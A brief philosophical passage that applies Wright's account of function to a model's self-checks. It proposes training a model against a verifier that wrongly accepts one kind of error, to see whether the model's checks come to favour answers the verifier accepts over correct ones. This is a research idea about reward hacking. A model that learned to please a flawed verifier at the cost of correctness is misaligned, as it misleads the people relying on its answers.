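On Wright's account, a check's function also depends on the verifier. As long as the verifier is always right, catching errors and getting the verifier to accept the answer are the same thing, just as flies and small dark moving things are for the frog. The two differ when the verifier makes mistakes. A researcher could train a model with a verifier that always accepts one kind of wrong answer, and see whether the model's checks begin to replace right answers with wrong ones of that kind.
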